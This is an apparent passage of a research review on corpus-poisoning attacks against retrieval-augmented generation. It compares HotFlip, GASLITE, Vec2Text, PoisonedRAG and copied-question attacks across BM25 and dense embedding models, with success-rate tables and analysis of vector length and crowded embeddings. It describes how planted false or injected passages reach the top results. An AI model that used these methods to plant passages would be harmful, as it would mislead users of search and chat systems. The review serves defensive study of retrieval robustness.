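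In the second test, the researchers loaded the seven Harry Potter books into OpenWebUI, an open-source chat application with RAG, using its default settings. The retriever was therefore MiniLM, one of the more resistant models in the main experiment. They inserted ten passages from that experiment at random points in the first book, each beginning with a statement that Harry was self-absorbed and didn't deserve his fame. The application then cut the books into chunks, often joining a planted passage to ordinary text. Across 20 questions about how the books portray Harry, a planted passage was among the three chunks given to the language model in 65% of cases, and the model's answers took a negative view of Harry in 35%. When the researchers planted only the opening statement, these figures were 5% and 0%.

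The test was small, with seven novels and 20 questions. But the researchers optimised the passages on web-search queries and never adapted them to the books, the questions or the chunking, so success did not depend on a close match between the sample queries and the real ones.

### Three newer embedding models

Ben-Tov and Sharif also attacked three newer models. The smallest Qwen3-Embedding (0.6 billion parameters) and Stella (1.5 billion) are based on large language models, while GTE-ModernBERT uses an updated version of BERT. For known queries, one optimised passage always reached the top ten on all three. It ranked first for every query on GTE-ModernBERT and for 96% on Qwen3-Embedding and Stella.

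Optimisation was unnecessary on Qwen3-Embedding. A passage containing the fixed statement and a copy of the query ranked in the top ten for every query and first for 98%, more than the optimised passage did. Passages with the copied query ranked in the top ten for 80% of queries on Stella and 47% on GTE-ModernBERT.

On GTE-ModernBERT, ten optimised passages reached the top ten for 53% of unseen queries about a topic, compared with 43% on Qwen3-Embedding and 20% on Stella. The first two figures are within the older models' range, and Stella's is below it. Ben-Tov and Sharif suspect that a search adapted to larger models would do better against Stella. Three models, none of them very large, are too few to show whether newer embedding models are generally harder to poison.

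### How long vectors inflate the score

With the plain dot product, a passage can also score higher by having a longer vector, a weakness that cosine similarity removes. A long enough vector would outscore the genuine passages for every query within 90 degrees of it, including queries it hardly resembles.

The attacker still has to find text for which the model produces a long vector, and this is possible on Contriever. For the question about Hopalong Cassidy's horse, the fine-tuned version gave the best genuine passage a score of 1.97. The query scored 2.36 with itself, and the planted passage scored 4.29. No vector of the query's length could score more than 2.36, so the planted passage's vector must have been at least 1.8 times as long as the query's.

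Zhong and colleagues confirmed that vector length matters by capping it. With 50 planted passages, their attack on the original Contriever succeeded for 99.4% of queries. When they shortened every passage vector longer than 1.75 to that length, the same passages succeeded for only 0.6% of queries, and with cosine similarity they succeeded for none. But Zhong and colleagues had optimised these passages for a retriever without a cap, and Ben-Tov and Sharif showed that attackers can also find effective passages for retrievers that use cosine similarity from the start.

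In Ben-Tov and Sharif's experiment with topics, the four dot-product retrievers returned planted passages for 79% of queries on average, and the five cosine retrievers for 52%. Much of this gap comes from the two Contriever models. The other two dot-product retrievers averaged 58%, which is lower than the cosine retrievers E5 and Arctic. The attack could not produce especially long vectors with the dot-product version of MPNet, and Ben-Tov and Sharif could not say why. DPR also uses the dot product, and it was the hardest single-vector retriever to attack in Zhong's study. The dot product therefore gives attackers something to exploit, but how much they can gain from it depends on the model.

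### Crowded embeddings

For retrievers that use cosine similarity, it also matters how much the embeddings crowd into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. If vectors with 768 entries pointed in random directions, the cosine of two unrelated texts would typically be within a few hundredths of zero. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that this is roughly true of MiniLM, but that on E5 even random pairs of texts have high cosine similarity. Among the cosine-based retrievers, those with more crowded embeddings tended to be easier to attack.

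The worked example suggests a reason. If a passage is placed at the average direction of a large group of query vectors, its mean cosine with them is close to the square root of the average cosine between pairs of queries. The passage's mean cosine is about 0.84 when the average between pairs is 0.7, but only 0.22 when that average is 0.05. An attacker therefore starts much closer to the queries, on average, in a crowded space.

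Crowding is only part of the explanation, because the genuine passages lie in the same cone. On E5, the best genuine passage about Hopalong Cassidy's horse had a similarity of 0.905, and a passage at 0.84 would have lost to it. The outcome depends on how much closer a genuine answer is to the query than the centre of the group is, which crowding alone does not determine.

The evidence for the pattern is also thin, since it rests on five retrievers. A rough measure of crowding is the average similarity between the unrelated offensive statements and the queries, which was 0.69 on E5, 0.40 on GTR-T5, 0.17 on Arctic, 0.02 on MiniLM and 0.00 on the cosine version of MPNet. Arctic was the easiest to attack but only the third most crowded. The other four rank in the same order on crowding as on success rates for topic queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif present the link as a correlation and leave the cause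 to later work. They suggest training models to spread their embeddings out, as the developers of EmbeddingGemma 2 already do, but they did not test whether this helps.

### What access the attacks need

HotFlip and GASLITE need the retriever's weights and a sample of queries, though the queries are easy to obtain. Ben-Tov and Sharif had a language model write about 250 queries on each topic, and passages made with these sometimes did about as well as passages made with real queries. Each GASLITE passage took roughly an hour to make on one consumer graphics card.

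An attacker without the weights might optimise passages on a public model instead, but these mostly fail on the unknown one. Zhong's passages for the original Contriever reached fewer than 0.5% of queries on the fine-tuned version and none on unrelated models. GASLITE passages carried over between some close relatives, such as the two versions of Contriever, the two of MPNet, and E5 and Arctic (which its developers built from E5), but otherwise rarely worked on a second model. This limited transfer fits the idea that optimised passages exploit quirks of one model's embeddings, because a passage whose meaning matched the query should also have ranked high on other retrievers that match meaning.

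An operator who keeps the choice of retriever secret, or trains a private one, therefore gains some protection. Two later methods reduce what the attacker has to know.

#### Turning embeddings back into text

In 2023, John Morris and colleagues introduced Vec2Text, a pair of language models that reconstruct a text from its embedding. The first model writes a guess. The second compares the guess's embedding with the target, revises the wording, and repeats this until the two embeddings are close. To train the models, an attacker needs many texts and their embeddings but not the embedding model's weights. Companies such as OpenAI and Cohere sell embeddings of text that customers send them, so an attacker could buy the training data.

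Morris's group was concerned with privacy, since Vec2Text can reveal documents from stored embeddings. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems*, Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues (2024) turned it into a poisoning attack. They averaged the embeddings of each cluster of queries and had Vec2Text write a passage for the average. Training took about five days on a high-end graphics processor, but each passage then took five seconds. HotFlip took about two hours per passage on the same hardware, so they tested it only with ten passages. The table shows the percentage of new Natural Questions queries with a planted passage in the top ten on GTR-T5. The last column shows the results of inserting the average vectors without any text.

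| Planted passages | HotFlip | Vec2Text | Exact average vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 20.6 |
| 100 | Not run | 6.1 | 49.3 |
| 1,000 | Not run | 26.8 | 77.9 |

Vec2Text is faster than HotFlip but less precise. In one example, its passage had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the average query, while HotFlip's had 0.96. With ten passages each, HotFlip's passages reached the top hundred for 10.5% of queries and Vec2Text's for 3.6%. But an attacker can make a thousand Vec2Text passages, less than 0.04% of the corpus, in under an hour and a half. The last column shows that a more accurate inversion method would be much more dangerous.

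A separate paper on the poisoning results, *Does Vec2Text Pose a New Corpus Poisoning Threat?* (Zhuang, Koopman and Zuccon, 2024), calls the threat serious "under certain conditions". Those conditions are fairly restrictive, since the attacker has to know which embedding service the operator uses and plant many passages. The researchers tested only one retriever, whose weights are public. Their example passage resembled a garbled question and asserted nothing, so it would push genuine results down the list without spreading a false claim.

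#### Imitating a document instead of a query

The other method needs no sample queries. In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025) took a document already in the corpus and generated a text with nearly the same embedding but mostly different words. If the original ranks high for some query, its imitation should too, so the attacker doesn't have to guess what users will ask. One small network alters the vectors of the document's tokens, and another turns the altered vectors back into words. The result looks more like ordinary language than a HotFlip passage does, so it is harder for a filter to spot.

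They tested the method on SimLM, a BERT-type retriever, with six collections. For each sampled query, they imitated the top-ranked document. The imitation reached the top ten for 32% to 50% of queries, depending on the collection, compared with 45% to 77% for HotFlip. The two methods reached the top fifty about equally often. Each imitation took around two minutes to generate, about a quarter of the time a fast version of HotFlip needed.

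The researchers also checked whether the imitations answered the queries, which makes their study the most direct test of premise 3. GPT-4o-mini classified 94% to 99% of the imitations as not answering them. Three experts in information retrieval then read a sample of 30 and agreed that 90% did not. Many of these imitations had still displaced genuine results.

The method still needs SimLM's weights. The finished texts transferred to four other ranking models, including DPR and a newer version of ColBERT, better than HotFlip passages did on most collections. But the measure of success is lenient, since a planted text only has to outrank the lowest-ranked relevant document. On a collection with about 95 relevant documents per query, texts made by adding random noise to the embeddings succeeded 74% of the time by this measure, although they reached SimLM's top ten for only 2% of queries. The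 transfer results are therefore weak evidence that the imitations would reach the top results of an unknown retriever.

### What remains of premise 3

Premise 3 is false as a general claim about dense retrievers, because a retriever trained on ordinary text can place senseless text close to a query. An attacker with the retriever's weights can make a passage rank first for a known query even if the passage has nothing to do with the query's subject. On most of the retrievers that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested, ten passages captured over half of the unseen queries on a topic.

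The evidence better supports a narrower version of the premise, that an attacker who has neither the weights nor a supply of the model's embeddings usually has to write about the query's subject, or copy its words, to reach the top results. Keyword matching imposes a similar requirement even on attackers with access to the retriever, because a passage has to contain words from the query to score at all. For broad groups of queries, the only direct comparison favours BM25. For a single known query, copying the question can defeat both kinds of retriever.

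## Plain-language false passages that copy the question

False answers are a counterexample to premise 4, that a passage really about the query is unlikely to serve an attacker. A passage claiming that Tim Cook runs OpenAI is about who runs OpenAI, so a retriever that matches meaning well should return it to anyone who asks.

### Two passages that differ in one name

Suppose a user asks "Who designed the clock tower in Elmsworth?", a question about an invented town. The corpus contains two short passages, the first true and the second false:

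- Harriet Cole designed the clock tower in Elmsworth.
- Martin Reyes designed the clock tower in Elmsworth.

BM25 gives them the same score because they have the same length and share the same words with the question. The architect's name adds nothing because the user didn't type it. Suppose the corpus holds 1,000,000 passages with an average of 100 words, and "Elmsworth" occurs in 100 of them, while "designed", "clock" and "tower" occur in 10,000 each. If the remaining words carry no weight, each passage scores 36.92 with the usual settings.

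An embedding model also processes the names, so the two passages' vectors will differ slightly. But nothing in the question makes one name a better match than the other. If the true passage has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the question, the false one might have 0.89 or 0.91. For a real building, the model might have learned the right name in training, but Wu and colleagues' tests with one changed fact suggest that this helps very little.

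The attacker can break the tie by putting the question in front of the false passage. This raises the passage's BM25 score from 36.92 to 41.61. In a dense retriever, it usually brings the passage's embedding closer to the question's, because the passage now contains the question itself. The true statement may already be at a disadvantage. If it appears in an ordinary 100-word chunk that uses each of the four words once, the chunk would score only 23.03 under BM25, and its embedding would also reflect the rest of the text.

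### How PoisonedRAG builds a passage

Zou and colleagues turned this into a general method. The wording that gets a passage retrieved is not always the wording that leads the language model to give the false answer, so they wrote a separate piece of text for each purpose and joined the two.

GPT-4 wrote the part of the passage that carries the false claim, about 30 words of ordinary prose, from the question and the answer the attacker wanted. The researchers then gave the text to a language model as its only context. If the model didn't give the attacker's answer, GPT-4 wrote a new version. It needed between 1.2 and 2.7 attempts on average, depending on the dataset.

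In the black-box form of the attack, the other piece is the question, copied word for word. The attacker needs to know what users will ask but doesn't need access to the retriever, the corpus or the operator's language model. The white-box form starts from the same copy and adjusts its wording with HotFlip.

The experiments used 100 factual questions from each of three datasets. For each question, the researchers planted five passages, Contriever retrieved five passages, and PaLM 2 wrote the answer. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of retrieved passages that were planted, and the second is the percentage of questions for which PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer.

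| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100 / 3 | 100 / 6 | 100 / 2 |
| Senseless passages made with Zhong's method | 99 / 1 | 100 / 1 | 97 / 3 |
| The false text alone | 48 / 69 | 99 / 100 | 36 / 57 |
| The question and the false text (black-box) | 96 / 97 | 100 / 99 | 89 / 91 |
| The optimised question and the false text (white-box) | 100 / 97 | 100 / 94 | 94 / 90 |

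The row for the false text alone is the most direct test of premise 4. Nobody copied the question into these passages or optimised them for the retriever, yet they took 36% to 99% of the places in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million genuine passages. GPT-4 had seen the question, so it may have reused some of its words. The figure for HotpotQA is probably very high because its questions combine facts about several things. A passage written for such a question can mention all of them, while the genuine evidence is spread over several articles.

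Copying the question closed most of the remaining gap. Optimisation then added at most five percentage points to the share of places, and the model gave the attacker's answer no more often than before. The senseless passages filled nearly every place but contained no claim for the model to repeat, so optimisation alone is of limited use for spreading a false claim.

The results varied little between dense retrievers. With ANCE and fine-tuned Contriever, black-box passages filled 91% to 100% of the places. The comparison did not include BM25.

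The answer rates are mostly of historical interest now because the language models, among them PaLM 2, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, date from 2023. Scoring answers by searching for the target phrase also slightly overstated the rates for some models. On Natural Questions, this method gave GPT-4 a rate of 97%, while people who read the answers put it at 92%. The retrieval figures do not depend on which language model answers the question.

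### When true passages copy the question too

Zhang and colleagues tested thirteen attacks, including both forms of PoisonedRAG, under the same conditions. Seven are meant to make the system give a chosen answer, and six to make it refuse to answer, though three of those six do so only when the query contains a trigger phrase. The retriever was again Contriever, but with cosine similarity instead of the dot product, and GPT-4o-mini wrote and judged the answers.

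The researchers used five standard datasets and made two expanded versions of each, for fifteen in all. The medium expansion added five passages supporting the correct answer to each target question, and the large one added thirty. The table shows the results for black-box PoisonedRAG, again as the percentage of places filled and the percentage of questions answered as the attacker wanted.

| Dataset | Original corpus | Five correct passages added per question | Thirty correct passages added per question |
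|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 96 / 62 | 48 / 11 | 19 / 3 |
| HotpotQA | 100 / 81 | 50 / 20 | 18 / 5 |
| MS MARCO | 93 / 81 | 57 / 30 | 27 / 8 |
| BoolQ | 96 / 65 | 53 / 35 | 23 / 11 |
| SQuAD | 95 / 91 | 44 / 21 | 12 / 4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a corpus rich in correct information offers a simple layer of protection. But according to their appendix, GPT-4o-mini wrote the correct passages they added, and they put the target question in front of each one to bring it closer to the query, as the attacker does. An encyclopedia article or a company manual doesn't normally open with the exact question a user will type, so ordinary coverage of a subject would probably protect a system less than the added passages did.

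The same detail makes the experiment a good test of whether a dense retriever favours true passages. In the medium expansion, Contriever selects five passages from a set of five false and five true ones, all of which begin with the question. If it selected at random, 50% of the retrieved passages would be false. The actual share ranged from 44% to 57%, with an average of 50% across the five datasets. In the large expansion, random selection from 35 passages would make the share 14%, and the actual average was 20%. Contriever showed no sign of favouring the true passages, though the true and false passages may have differed in length or style, which could explain the excess in the large expansion.

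Results were similar for the fine-tuned version of Contriever and for ANCE. On Natural Questions, false passages took 50% of the places in the medium expansion with fine-tuned Contriever and 53% with ANCE.

Once five correct passages were available, the language model resisted the false passages better than the retriever did. On Natural Questions, false passages filled about half of the places, but the model gave the attacker's answer for only 11% of questions. When retrieved texts disagreed, it mostly followed the correct ones, perhaps because they matched what it had learned in training. An attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* was harder to resist. Its passages also begin with the question, but they mention the correct answer alongside the false one. They filled only 40% of the places in the medium expansion, yet the model gave the attacker's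 answer for 50% of questions.

The results also depended on which model wrote the false texts. Black-box PoisonedRAG reached 62% on the original Natural Questions corpus when GPT-4o-mini wrote them. When GPT-4.1 wrote them and GPT-4o-mini still answered the questions, it reached 84%, although the planted passages filled slightly fewer places. GPT-4o-mini often failed to write a text that passed the attacker's own check, which accounts for much of the difference from the 97% in the original study.

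The seven attacks that aim at a chosen answer succeeded on 51% to 97% of Natural Questions queries with the original corpus, 4% to 50% with the medium expansion and 0% to 20% with the large one. One of the simplest, which follows the copied question with an instruction to give the false answer, succeeded on 94% with the original corpus.

In that attack, the retriever also responded to meaning in a way that helped the attacker. In the medium expansion, the instructions filled only 20% of the places on Contriever, while PoisonedRAG's false statements filled 48%. Contriever apparently ranked passages higher when they read like answers. This pattern did not hold on the fine-tuned version, where both kinds of passage filled 50%.

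#### Cosine similarity and the dot product

Zhang and colleagues call the dot product the more vulnerable of the two measures. Their results support this for optimised passages but not for plain ones. The table gives the percentage of places that planted passages filled on Natural Questions.

| Attack | Cosine similarity | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box PoisonedRAG | 96 | 94 |
| White-box PoisonedRAG | 96 | 98 |
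| AGGD, a faster relative of HotFlip | 78 | 90 |
| BadRAG, for queries with a trigger phrase | 37 | 72 |
| Phantom, for queries with a trigger phrase | 0 | 95 |

The last three attacks use the retriever's weights to search for effective wording, so they can exploit vector length. A passage that copies the question and continues in ordinary prose does not depend on vector length, so switching to cosine similarity gives no protection against it.

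#### Why copying may work less well on DPR

Some dense retrievers are more vulnerable to false passages than others. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) reports results for its own black-box poisoning attack on different retrievers, using the same questions and planted passages. The attack planted five passages per question, and 86% of them reached the top five on Contriever, 81% on ANCE and 43% on DPR. The attacker's answer appeared for 59% of questions on Contriever, 59% on ANCE and 41% on DPR.

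One possible reason is that DPR uses separate networks for questions and passages. The passage network may give a planted copy of a question a vector that is not close to the one the question network gives the same words. PoisonedRAG assumes that nothing is more similar to a question than the question itself, and that assumption is less secure for DPR. Even so, more than four in ten of the planted passages reached the top five.

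### Copied questions under BM25

BM25's formula favours short passages that contain every word of the query, so copying the question into a false passage should work well. Zou et al., Zhang et al., and Ben-Tov and Sharif did not test this, because they ran their attacks only on dense retrievers.

Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, compared the keyword retriever BM25 with BGE-small, a dense retriever with 33 million parameters, on the same queries and documents. They used 300 queries from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims and research abstracts, and 323 mostly short queries from NFCorpus, a collection of medical documents. For each query, they planted five documents that began with the exact query and continued with an instruction of the kind used in prompt injection.

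| Collection and measure | BM25 | BGE-small |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact: queries with a planted document in the top ten | 100% | 100% |
| SciFact: nDCG@10 before and after the attack | 66.2, then 25.5 | 71.3, then 27.1 |
| NFCorpus: queries with a planted document in the top ten | 87.6% | 98.8% |
| NFCorpus: nDCG@10 before and after the attack | 30.8, then 18.1 | 34.5, then 20.5 |

The two retrievers lost almost the same share of their ranking quality, about 62% on SciFact and 41% on NFCorpus. However, BM25 kept planted documents out of the top ten for about one NFCorpus query in eight. The shortness of the queries, which average only two or three significant words, probably helps explain this. Many genuine documents repeat such words several times, which can be enough under BM25 to outrank a document that contains them once.

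Sung and colleagues also planted the copied queries with nothing after them. For BM25, adding the instruction made no difference on SciFact and very little on NFCorpus, so the copied query caused nearly all of the effect. The instruction mattered more for BGE-small. On NFCorpus, its nDCG@10 fell to 13.7 when the planted documents contained only the query, compared with 20.5 when the instruction followed. The instruction seems to have moved the documents' embeddings away from those of the queries, but not far enough to keep the documents out of the top ten.

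An attacker may not need to copy the whole question. The researchers took 162 longer SciFact queries, averaging between ten and eleven significant words, and copied a few random words from each. With two words, a planted document reached the top ten for 39.5% of the queries, and with four words it did so for 89.5%. The system tested combined BM25 with latent semantic analysis, an older way of representing documents as vectors that ignores word order. These figures therefore don't show how well partial copying works on BM25 alone.

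One study of this size is weak evidence for a general comparison. Both collections hold only a few thousand documents, BGE-small is a small model, and the planted documents contained instructions instead of false answers. That last difference should matter little for BM25, which would score a false answer of the same length about as high, or higher if the answer repeated words from the question. The larger uncertainty is how the two families compare on millions of passages, where more genuine documents compete for each query. Still, the results match what the formula predicts and don't support the idea that BGE-small's embeddings make copying harder.

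### A study that found almost no success against BM25

*RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict this. In its tests on Natural Questions, attacks on an undefended dense retriever succeeded in 3% to 10% of cases. Against BM25, the success rate was zero with up to 20% of the samples poisoned and 1.1% with 30% poisoned.

A language model created the planted passages by rewriting the genuine passage for each question, adding invented statements, reversing key facts or inserting faulty reasoning. The rewrites did not begin with the question, and they mostly kept the original passage's keywords. A false passage therefore shared roughly the same words with the question as the genuine one did, so BM25 gave it no extra boost, as in the Elmsworth example before the attacker copies the question.

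But similar wording does not fully explain a rate of zero. Kumar and colleagues argue that BM25 can rarely distinguish the two passages because they share the query's terms. If so, the false one should come first about half the time. It may have ranked lower because the invented statements made it longer, and BM25 gives longer passages lower scores. The software might also have listed the genuine passage first whenever the two scores were equal.

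The study counted an attack as successful only if the false passage ranked above the genuine one and also misled the language model. A low success rate could therefore mean that BM25 ranked the false passage lower, or that the model read it and still answered correctly. The study does not report the two separately, which makes the cause of a low rate harder to identify.

BM25 also performed very badly in this study even before any poisoning, placing the genuine passage in the top five for only 6.8% of questions, compared with 28.2% for the dense retriever. BM25 did far better when Li and colleagues ran it on the full Natural Questions collection, so either the test set was unusual or something was wrong with the BM25 setup. A retriever that finds so few relevant passages will often miss the false ones too.

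The success rates are also based on few queries, because they cover only those for which a poisoned passage was among the retrieved candidates. There were between 33 and 190 of these, depending on the share of poisoned samples. With 30% of samples poisoned, the rates correspond to about two successful attacks on BM25 and ten on the dense retriever. The dense retriever's rate also rose and fell as the share increased, which suggests that chance played a large part.

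The most likely explanation is that the rewrites gave the attacker no advantage in keyword matching and this version of BM25 barely worked. The effect of the language model is unknown. Kumar and colleagues do not present the result as a reason to use BM25, and they acknowledge that a real attacker could write passages that suit both keyword and embedding retrieval. They had not yet tested passages in PoisonedRAG's format, so the study does not measure the effect of copying the question.

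### Planted pages in AI search

Similar attacks also work on the public web. For the BBC article *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, published in February 2026, the journalist Thomas Germain put a page on his own website that falsely ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude did not. The page directly answered the question Germain asked, and it had almost no competition from other pages on such an odd subject.

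Evidence on organised campaigns is more contested. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by the Pravda network, a large group of sites that republish Russian propaganda. It reported in March 2025 that the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their responses. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues found that only about 5% of responses in their own tests repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. They attributed these responses mainly to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. That fits the laboratory results, in which a planted passage did best when few true passages competed with it.

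None of these cases helps decide between keyword matching and embeddings. The companies do not fully disclose how their products choose pages, and web search engines use links and other signals besides the text. The Pravda network's claims could have reached some of the chatbots through training data rather than search.

### When users change the wording

An attacker who copies a question has to guess how users will phrase it, and embeddings can help the attacker by matching meaning even when the wording differs. Zhang and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each question before the search, and black-box PoisonedRAG still produced the attacker's answer for 62% of questions, the same as without paraphrasing. The planted copy was evidently still close enough to the new wording to be retrieved.

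Larger changes to the question did reduce the effect. In a simulated multi-turn conversation, the software rewrote the user's last message to include the earlier turns. The planted passages then filled 65% of the places instead of 96%, and the attacker's answer appeared for 44% of questions.

Neither experiment included BM25. Because BM25 cannot match synonyms, rewording the question would probably lower a planted copy's score more than it would with the retrievers tested. Genuine passages that use the old word would also score lower, so the ranking might change less than the scores.

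Premise 4 is false for attackers who want to mislead people about the subject of their question. Their passages have to be about the query, so a retriever that matches meaning better should find them more reliably. The premise holds only for attackers with an unrelated message, such as an advertisement or an insult, who have to use part of the passage for words that fit the query.

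## Whether newer and larger embedding models are harder to poison

If Premise 5 is right, embedding models should get harder to poison as they get better at retrieval. Researchers can test this by running the same attack on older and newer models.

In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (January 2025), a group at the University of Amsterdam concluded that Zhong's attack is weaker against more advanced and recent retrievers. The group repeated the attack on the five single-vector retrievers from the original study and on two others, TAS-B and Dragon+. It also cut the time needed to make one passage from four hours to 15 minutes by targeting the average embedding of each batch of queries. With 50 planted passages on Natural Questions, the faster attack succeeded for 99% of new queries on the original Contriever and 19% on Dragon+, the most advanced retriever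 in the study. But it succeeded for only 12% on the Natural Questions version of DPR, the oldest of the seven.

### Thirteen retrievers under one attack

In April 2026, Li and colleagues, from the same group, extended the test to eight dense retrievers, six of which use language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used the retriever's weights to make 10 or 50 passages, each 50 tokens long, from a dataset's training queries. They counted the new queries for which the retriever placed at least one of these passages in its top twenty results, and averaged the counts over five runs.

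The method is close enough to the 2025 one to read the two sets of results together. Attacks on fine-tuned Contriever, the only model in both studies, had a success rate of 95.4% in the first study and 94.8% in the second. The table gives success rates for 50 passages on Natural Questions, with rows up to 2023 from *Reproducing HotFlip* and later rows from Li and colleagues.

| Retriever | Year | Parameters | Success rate |
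|---|---|---|---|
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 2020 | About 0.1 billion | 12.0% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 2020 | About 0.1 billion | 31.5% |
| ANCE | 2021 | About 0.1 billion | 43.4% |
| TAS-B | 2021 | About 0.1 billion | 23.9% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned | 2022 | About 0.1 billion | 95.4% |
| Dragon+ | 2023 | About 0.1 billion | 19.2% |
| BGE-M3 | 2024 | 0.6 billion | 21.2% |
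| Linq | 2024 | 7 billion | 14.8% |
| GTE | 2024 | 7 billion | 0.0% |
| ReasonIR | 2025 | 8 billion | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 2025 | 8 billion | 5.2% |
| DIVER | 2025 | 4 billion | 20.7% |
| ReasonEmbed | 2025 | 8 billion | 11.9% |

The six large models average 9%, while the five models from 2020 to 2023 other than Contriever average 26%, so newer retrievers resist this attack better on the whole. But the groups overlap. DPR, from 2020, did better than Linq and DIVER, which are four or five years newer, and about as well as ReasonEmbed. Familiarity with the questions does not seem to explain DPR's result, because the same version of DPR scored 4.7% on MS MARCO, where DIVER scored 8.4% and ReasonEmbed 10.1%.

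### How Contriever distorts the comparison

Adding Contriever to the older group would raise the group's average from 26% to 38% and make the progress look much larger. This matters because research on poisoning usually tests Contriever, which is also one of only two BERT-type retrievers in the 2026 comparison. The other, BGE-M3, did about as well on Natural Questions as DIVER, a model nearly seven times its size.

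Contriever is unusually weak mainly because an attacker can give a planted passage a very long vector. In one test on a small collection of arguments, the planted passages for Contriever had an average vector length of 8.51, five times the 1.69 of ordinary passages. On Dragon+, the planted passages' vectors were only 8% longer than normal. The attacker in this test had no sample queries and instead targeted clusters of passages from the corpus. Planted passages amounting to 0.01% of the corpus still reached the top twenty for more than 80% of queries on both versions of Contriever. The attack had very little effect on DPR or Dragon+.

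The fine-tuned version of Contriever is even easier to poison than the original attack study suggested. Zhong and colleagues reported that a single planted passage succeeded for 0.5% of Natural Questions queries on this model. When the Amsterdam group ran the original code, the figure was 48.4%. The group suspects a typing error and had received no reply from the original researchers. But a single typing error would not explain all the differences, because the rerun gave higher figures for this model on both datasets at all three numbers of planted passages. With 50 passages on MS MARCO, the success rate was 95.3% instead of 34.9%.

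### Better retrieval without better resistance

Premise 5 holds only if models that capture meaning better are also harder to poison. Newer models could resist poisoning for reasons unrelated to how well they capture meaning. The table compares ranking quality on HotpotQA, measured as nDCG@10 out of 100, with the success of 50 planted passages on HotpotQA and MS MARCO.

| Retriever | Ranking quality, HotpotQA | Attack success, HotpotQA | Attack success, MS MARCO |
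|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding | 76.8 | 11.0% | 0.3% |
| Linq | 76.4 | 43.8% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 73.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BGE-M3 | 69.5 | 55.0% | 6.1% |
| DIVER | 65.8 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned | 63.8 | 99.5% | 89.3% |
| ReasonIR | 62.8 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| ReasonEmbed | 44.4 | 24.1% | 10.1% |

Qwen3-Embedding and Linq rank HotpotQA passages almost equally well, but the attack succeeded four times as often on Linq. ReasonIR ranks them worse than BGE-M3 does, yet it returned a planted passage for less than 1% of queries, while BGE-M3 did so for more than half. Retrieval quality is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model will resist planted passages.

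Training for multi-step reasoning doesn't reliably help either. ReasonIR was among the most resistant models on all three datasets, but DIVER and ReasonEmbed were more vulnerable than Qwen3-Embedding on all three. Testing on a single dataset can also be misleading, since Linq looked nearly immune on MS MARCO but was one of the weakest models on HotpotQA.

### Size, training and crowded embeddings

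To isolate the effect of size, Li and colleagues attacked three models from the Qwen3-Embedding family. On HotpotQA, the attack success rate fell from 25.1% with 0.6 billion parameters to 11.0% with 8 billion. It also fell on MS MARCO, but on Natural Questions the 4-billion-parameter model resisted the attacks slightly better than the largest one.

This is the clearest evidence that larger models are harder to attack, but it comes from one model family, in which the embeddings grow from 1,024 entries to 4,096 along with the parameter count. Matching many queries at once may be harder in a space with more dimensions, or HotFlip may work less well on a bigger network. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

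Training can matter as much as size. ReasonEmbed and the largest Qwen3-Embedding have the same number of parameters and come from the same family of language models, but the attack succeeded more than twice as often against ReasonEmbed on both Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

Another possible cause is crowding, the tendency of embeddings to lie in a narrow cone. Li and colleagues measured it as the average cosine similarity between 100,000 random pairs of passages. They left out Contriever because its long vectors would have confounded the comparison. Among the other seven models, crowding correlated with attack success on MS MARCO at 0.91, which agrees with the pattern Ben-Tov and Sharif saw in older models.

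This correlation is fragile because it rests on only seven models, and four of them had success rates below 1% on MS MARCO. The result therefore depends heavily on how BGE-M3, DIVER and ReasonEmbed differ from the rest. Two other properties gave weaker results: how evenly a model uses the dimensions of its embeddings, and how strongly its weight matrices can amplify a change in the input. Neither had a statistically significant correlation with poisoning on any dataset.

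The researchers then trained the smallest Qwen3-Embedding on MS MARCO with a penalty for similar document embeddings, to try to reduce crowding. On a set of financial questions, the average similarity dropped from 0.801 to 0.139, and ranking quality stayed at 35.5. But the retrained model was no better overall at handling misspelled or reworded queries, although crowding had also correlated strongly with several of these weaknesses.

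That result gives reason to doubt that crowding causes vulnerability. But the researchers tested the retrained model only on changes to the query, so the result may not hold for poisoning. A planted passage aimed at the average of many queries might still be less effective when those queries lie further apart.

GTE's perfect score remains unexplained. One possible reason is that GTE lets every token draw on every other token. To test this, the group converted the small Qwen3-Embedding to work the same way and trained it further on MS MARCO, but this did not consistently improve robustness. The conversion may have needed far more training, and GTE's developers have not published enough about their training to show what else might be responsible.

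### What a failed attack shows

The smallest Qwen3-Embedding looks much less safe in Ben-Tov and Sharif's experiments. Their attack, GASLITE, reached the top ten for 43% of unseen queries about a topic, with rates from 26% for iPhones to 74% for Harry Potter. The two studies attacked the same model under very different conditions.

| Condition | Li and colleagues | Ben-Tov and Sharif |
|---|---|---|
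| Attack | HotFlip | GASLITE |
| Planted passages | 50 | 10 |
| Content of each passage | 50 optimised tokens | A fixed statement and 100 optimised tokens |
| Target queries | HotpotQA questions on any subject | Web searches on one topic |
| Results counted | Top 20 | Top 10 |
| Success rate | 25% | 43% |

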